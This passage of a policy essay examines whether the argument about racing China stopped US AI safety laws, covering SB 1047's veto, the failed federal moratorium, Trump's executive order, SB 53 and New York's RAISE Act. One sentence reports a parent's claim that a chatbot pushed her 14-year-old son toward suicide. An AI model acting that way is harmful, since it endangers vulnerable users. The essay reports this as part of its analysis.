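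Other opponents cited leadership or security more generally. SIIA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024) listed national security after innovation and California's economy. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* warned of damage to America's "global leadership in AI". Mozilla (2024), writing with EleutherAI and Hugging Face, was instead concerned about open-source developers, and NetChoice (2024) and its cosigners wanted the state to regulate the misuse of models rather than their development.

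Eight California Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Zoe Lofgren, also opposed the bill, according to Roll Call (2024). Lofgren's own letter to Wiener, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), doesn't mention China, and its one line on American competitiveness is about open-source models. She mainly objected that the bill held developers to tests and guidance that didn't exist yet. She also thought nobody would build a product on a model whose developer could "pull the plug at any time". Wiener replied, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), that promoting innovation and protecting the public were "complementary", which is close to what Schumer had said the year before.

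Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024) did not mention China in his veto message. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was being used for something risky. The closest he came to the race argument was a worry about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". He also agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

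Newsom could easily have written in his veto message that California must not help China, but he didn't. A governor can leave his real reasons out of a veto message, though. One reason Newsom did give, the bill's focus on large models, looks doubtful in hindsight, because exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 asked much less of developers, so the burden on the industry probably mattered more to him than his message suggests. Talk of China may have added to that concern, but he never singled it out in public.

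### The ten-year moratorium

The race argument was tested more directly in 2025, because the people making it were asking Congress to pass a measure. In May, the House of Representatives put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into its budget bill. Arbel and Tokson record that the head of a technology trade group called the ban "important in the race against China", and that advertisements for it warned that "we can't let China get the upper hand". Supporters also made a simpler argument about compliance. Sam Altman told Senator Ted Cruz that it was hard to imagine OpenAI complying with fifty different sets of rules.

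Many Republicans were unpersuaded. On 27 June seventeen Republican governors (2025) asked congressional leaders to remove the ban. They accepted most of the race framing, calling AI dominance "the next front in industrial competition" with "Communist China" and boasting that their states had banned companies linked to China from buying farmland. But they wrote that America "should not sacrifice the health, safety, and prosperity of its people in this fight". They wanted to keep laws their states had already passed, such as Arkansas's ban on AI-made sexual images of real people and Utah's rule that companies disclose when a customer is talking to an AI.

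Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, describe other influences on senators. Parents whose children had died after being harmed online lobbied against the ban. One was Megan Garcia, who says a chatbot pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect country musicians from AI copies of their voices. The Senate's version also tied the ban to federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure, and Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans worried about their states' internet grants.

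The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, but the outcome was less certain than that margin suggests. Over the preceding weekend, Cruz and Blackburn had agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and performers' voices, but Blackburn then backed out. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" with her support, and Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, who opposed the ban, agreed that it had looked likely to survive only hours earlier. After the compromise failed, Cruz voted with the majority to remove the ban. He blamed Newsom, a teachers' union leader and China, among others.

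(Cruz offered no evidence that Beijing had lobbied for Arkansas's right to regulate AI.)

Senator Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who sponsored the amendment with Blackburn, said that removing the ban would let Congress work on a federal framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. So politicians who all wanted to beat China voted against a measure that its supporters had presented as necessary for doing so, because they also wanted to protect things closer to home.

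### The executive order

The administration tried again that autumn to put the ban in the annual defense bill. Raga Justin of Bloomberg Government reported that Republican governors Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Spencer Cox of Utah and Ron DeSantis of Florida were resisting. Rep. Matsui's office (2025) released a letter in which members of Congress opposed both the attempt and a planned executive order. Congress left the ban out of the bill.

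*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), the executive order Trump signed on 11 December 2025, begins with the claim that American leadership in AI will promote national security and "dominance across many domains". Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025) lists the administration's concerns that some state laws are too burdensome, ideologically biased, or bad for American leadership and innovation. Only the last concern is about competition, and a president could have the other two even if China had no AI companies.

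A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, but Congress can displace one and a court can strike one down, so the order relies on lawsuits and a future federal bill. Trump wants that bill to set a "minimally burdensome" national policy, as quoted in Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on “Ensuring a National Policy Framework* (2025). The order also threatens to withhold federal money, including broadband funds, from states that don't cooperate, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The Senate had removed a similar threat five months earlier.

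The order's opening also contains the best evidence for the critics. Trump writes that he revoked Biden's "attempt to paralyze this industry" as part of removing barriers to American leadership. This ended a binding safety rule, but Biden had imposed it by himself, so Trump didn't have to persuade anybody else. The race argument has been much less successful when its supporters needed a majority.

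### The state laws that passed

In August 2025, while California was considering new rules for frontier models, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Governor Newsom. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) argued that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and would benefit if those laws burdened their competitors "with inconsistent standards". He asked Newsom to imagine the Space Race if regulations had held back California's aerospace companies.

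Lehane's request was milder than his comparison suggests. He wanted California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. He wrote that the European code already created requirements similar to many that California was considering. It's odd to warn that rules will lose the race to China and then offer European rules as the solution, but he was objecting to duplication, and a company can do that while accepting quite a lot of regulation.

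Newsom signed SB 53 seven weeks later. Wiener had also written this bill, and he gave up a lot in it compared with SB 1047.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk was unreasonable | No ban |
| Switching models off | Developers had to be able to | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Reporting incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent |
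| Highest fine for a first violation | 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, so $10 million for a $100 million model | $1 million |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |

The dropped provisions were largely those that opponents had attacked in detail. Andreessen Horowitz and Lofgren had both objected to the shutdown requirement, and the firm had complained that auditors had no agreed standards to use. SB 53 kept the two provisions that Lofgren said she supported, whistleblower protection and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Newsom had also recruited experts after his veto to advise on guardrails, and their June 2025 report favored transparency.

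This suggests that specific complaints about cost and practicality shaped the law more than the general warning about China did. Changes to SB 1047 before the veto follow the same pattern. On 2 August 2024 Andreessen Horowitz complained that the bill covered anyone who adapted a large model, however little they spent, and that company officers could face perjury charges over their safety statements. The legislature then exempted adaptations costing less than $10 million and dropped the perjury clause. Both changes helped startups, which had been the firm's stated concern, and had little to do with the distance between American and Chinese models.

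New York's RAISE Act was weakened in a similar way. The version legislators passed in June 2025 forbade developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only if legislators amended it to be more like SB 53, and the amendments removed the ban. They also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, although developers must still report safety incidents within 72 hours. Hochul signed the act about a week after Trump's executive order, so the order evidently didn't deter New York from having a law. Illinois has also passed one, SB 315.

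In California and New York, governors accepted disclosure requirements but refused to let the law block a model's release. A governor trying to protect the American lead would have done roughly this, since reporting takes a developer very little time and blocking a release could delay it by months. A governor who only wanted to keep AI companies happy and in the state would have done the same, so we can't tell from the final laws which motive was at work. At most, the race argument helped to weaken these laws, but it didn't prevent them.

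### What voters said, and what they were asked

Transformer reported polls suggesting that 77 percent of Californians supported SB 1047, and the bill passed the state senate easily. Newsom vetoed it anyway, so public support wasn't enough to overcome the industry's objections.

National opinion also leans towards caution. In September 2026, a poll by the Associated Press and the research group NORC found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", though the Associated Press did not give the sample size in its report. A person can think AI is moving too fast and still not want America to slow down while China catches up, so this result doesn't show how much the race argument reduces support for safety rules. To measure that, a pollster could ask half the sample whether they support a safety rule, and ask the other half the same question after telling them that the rule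 might help China. The difference in support between the two halves would show the argument's effect.

The exit poll from the November elections has a different problem, which is that it asked about AI and data centers together. NBC found that 56 percent of voters called them a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, a figure Crowell & Moring also cite. A voter angry that a data center had raised their electricity bill would count toward the 56 percent, even if they had never heard of a frontier model and wanted none of the safety rules Congress is considering.

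The race argument didn't stop voters from passing more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers. Because America's biggest advantage over China is in computing power, such restrictions could shrink its lead more than a reporting rule would. Those voters either didn't believe the race argument, didn't think it applied to their town, or cared more about something else.

### The new Congress

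Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. That is enough to hold hearings and pass bills in the House, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so if everyone voted, Democrats would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump's opinion of the race with China therefore still matters a great deal, whatever voters think.

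The election also gave Democrats six more governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments. Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress. Wiener won a seat in the House, where he wants federal safety standards that outsiders verify, with fines for companies that violate them. His proposals include requirements he had to give up in California. Representative Ted Lieu, another California Democrat, plans to push an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to shut down their systems and let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.

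Two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Nathaniel Moran, chair the House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members. The members plan to help write AI bills and to act as a rapid-response group when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, using their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened. A caucus can't pass laws by itself, but this one shows that members of both parties think safety laws and American leadership are compatible.

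Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go much further, with a proposed bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. The race argument is strongest against rules such as a pause that binds only America.

### Why Congress hasn't passed a law

Congress might have failed to pass a comprehensive AI law even if nobody had mentioned China. Blackburn complained during the moratorium debate that Congress hadn't managed to legislate on online privacy either. Business groups also warned about China in the privacy debate, so the comparison is imperfect, but privacy bills were already failing before the race became a popular argument.

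Committee disputes unrelated to China also slow AI legislation. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House in January, hasn't ruled out a special panel on AI. Lau and colleagues report that some of the Democrats who will lead existing committees have lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who supported a joint committee on AI, lost the Democratic leadership race to Schumer. Schumer hasn't said whether he supports the idea.

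Partisanship only partly explains why AI laws have passed or failed. Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress in 2025 and 2026 and mostly focused on supporting innovation, according to the Associated Press. But Republican governors helped save state AI laws, and California Democrats helped defeat SB 1047. When Schumer announced his framework in 2023, he led the Senate and a Democrat was president. The Republican House made a law harder to pass, but Schumer's own roadmap a year later left the question of compulsory testing to committees.

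Lobbying is harder to separate from the race argument, because lobbyists often make that argument themselves. When Andreessen Horowitz campaigns against a bill and warns that it will help China, a legislator who votes no may be responding to the warning, the firm's money, or its argument about startups, and the vote doesn't show which. The moratorium at least shows that money and warnings about China together aren't always enough to win.

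The biggest obstacle may be preemption, which means federal law overriding state laws. Many in the industry want a single set of national rules, and many Democrats don't want to give up strong state laws for a weak federal one. Lori Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act, which would leave stricter state laws in place, still lacks Jay Obernolte's support. As of early December, lawmakers hadn't settled the dispute over preemption.

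The race argument probably matters more in the debate over preemption than anywhere else in Congress. It makes preemption look like a matter of national security, though companies would want a single set of rules anyway, to save money. Lofgren also wanted the federal government to handle the issue, and said so when House Science Committee Democrats welcomed Newsom's veto of California's bill. She had argued against the bill without mentioning China.

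Democrats and the White House could reach a deal. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested to the Associated Press that Democrats might align their proposals with a framework the White House sent to Congress in March 2026. According to the article, it asks for laws to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. Congress could pass all of these without requiring anyone to test a frontier model. If Congress instead passed a bill like Trahan's with bipartisan support and Trump vetoed it, giving China as his reason, critics of the race framing would have a much clearer example than SB 1047 of the race argument stopping an AI law.
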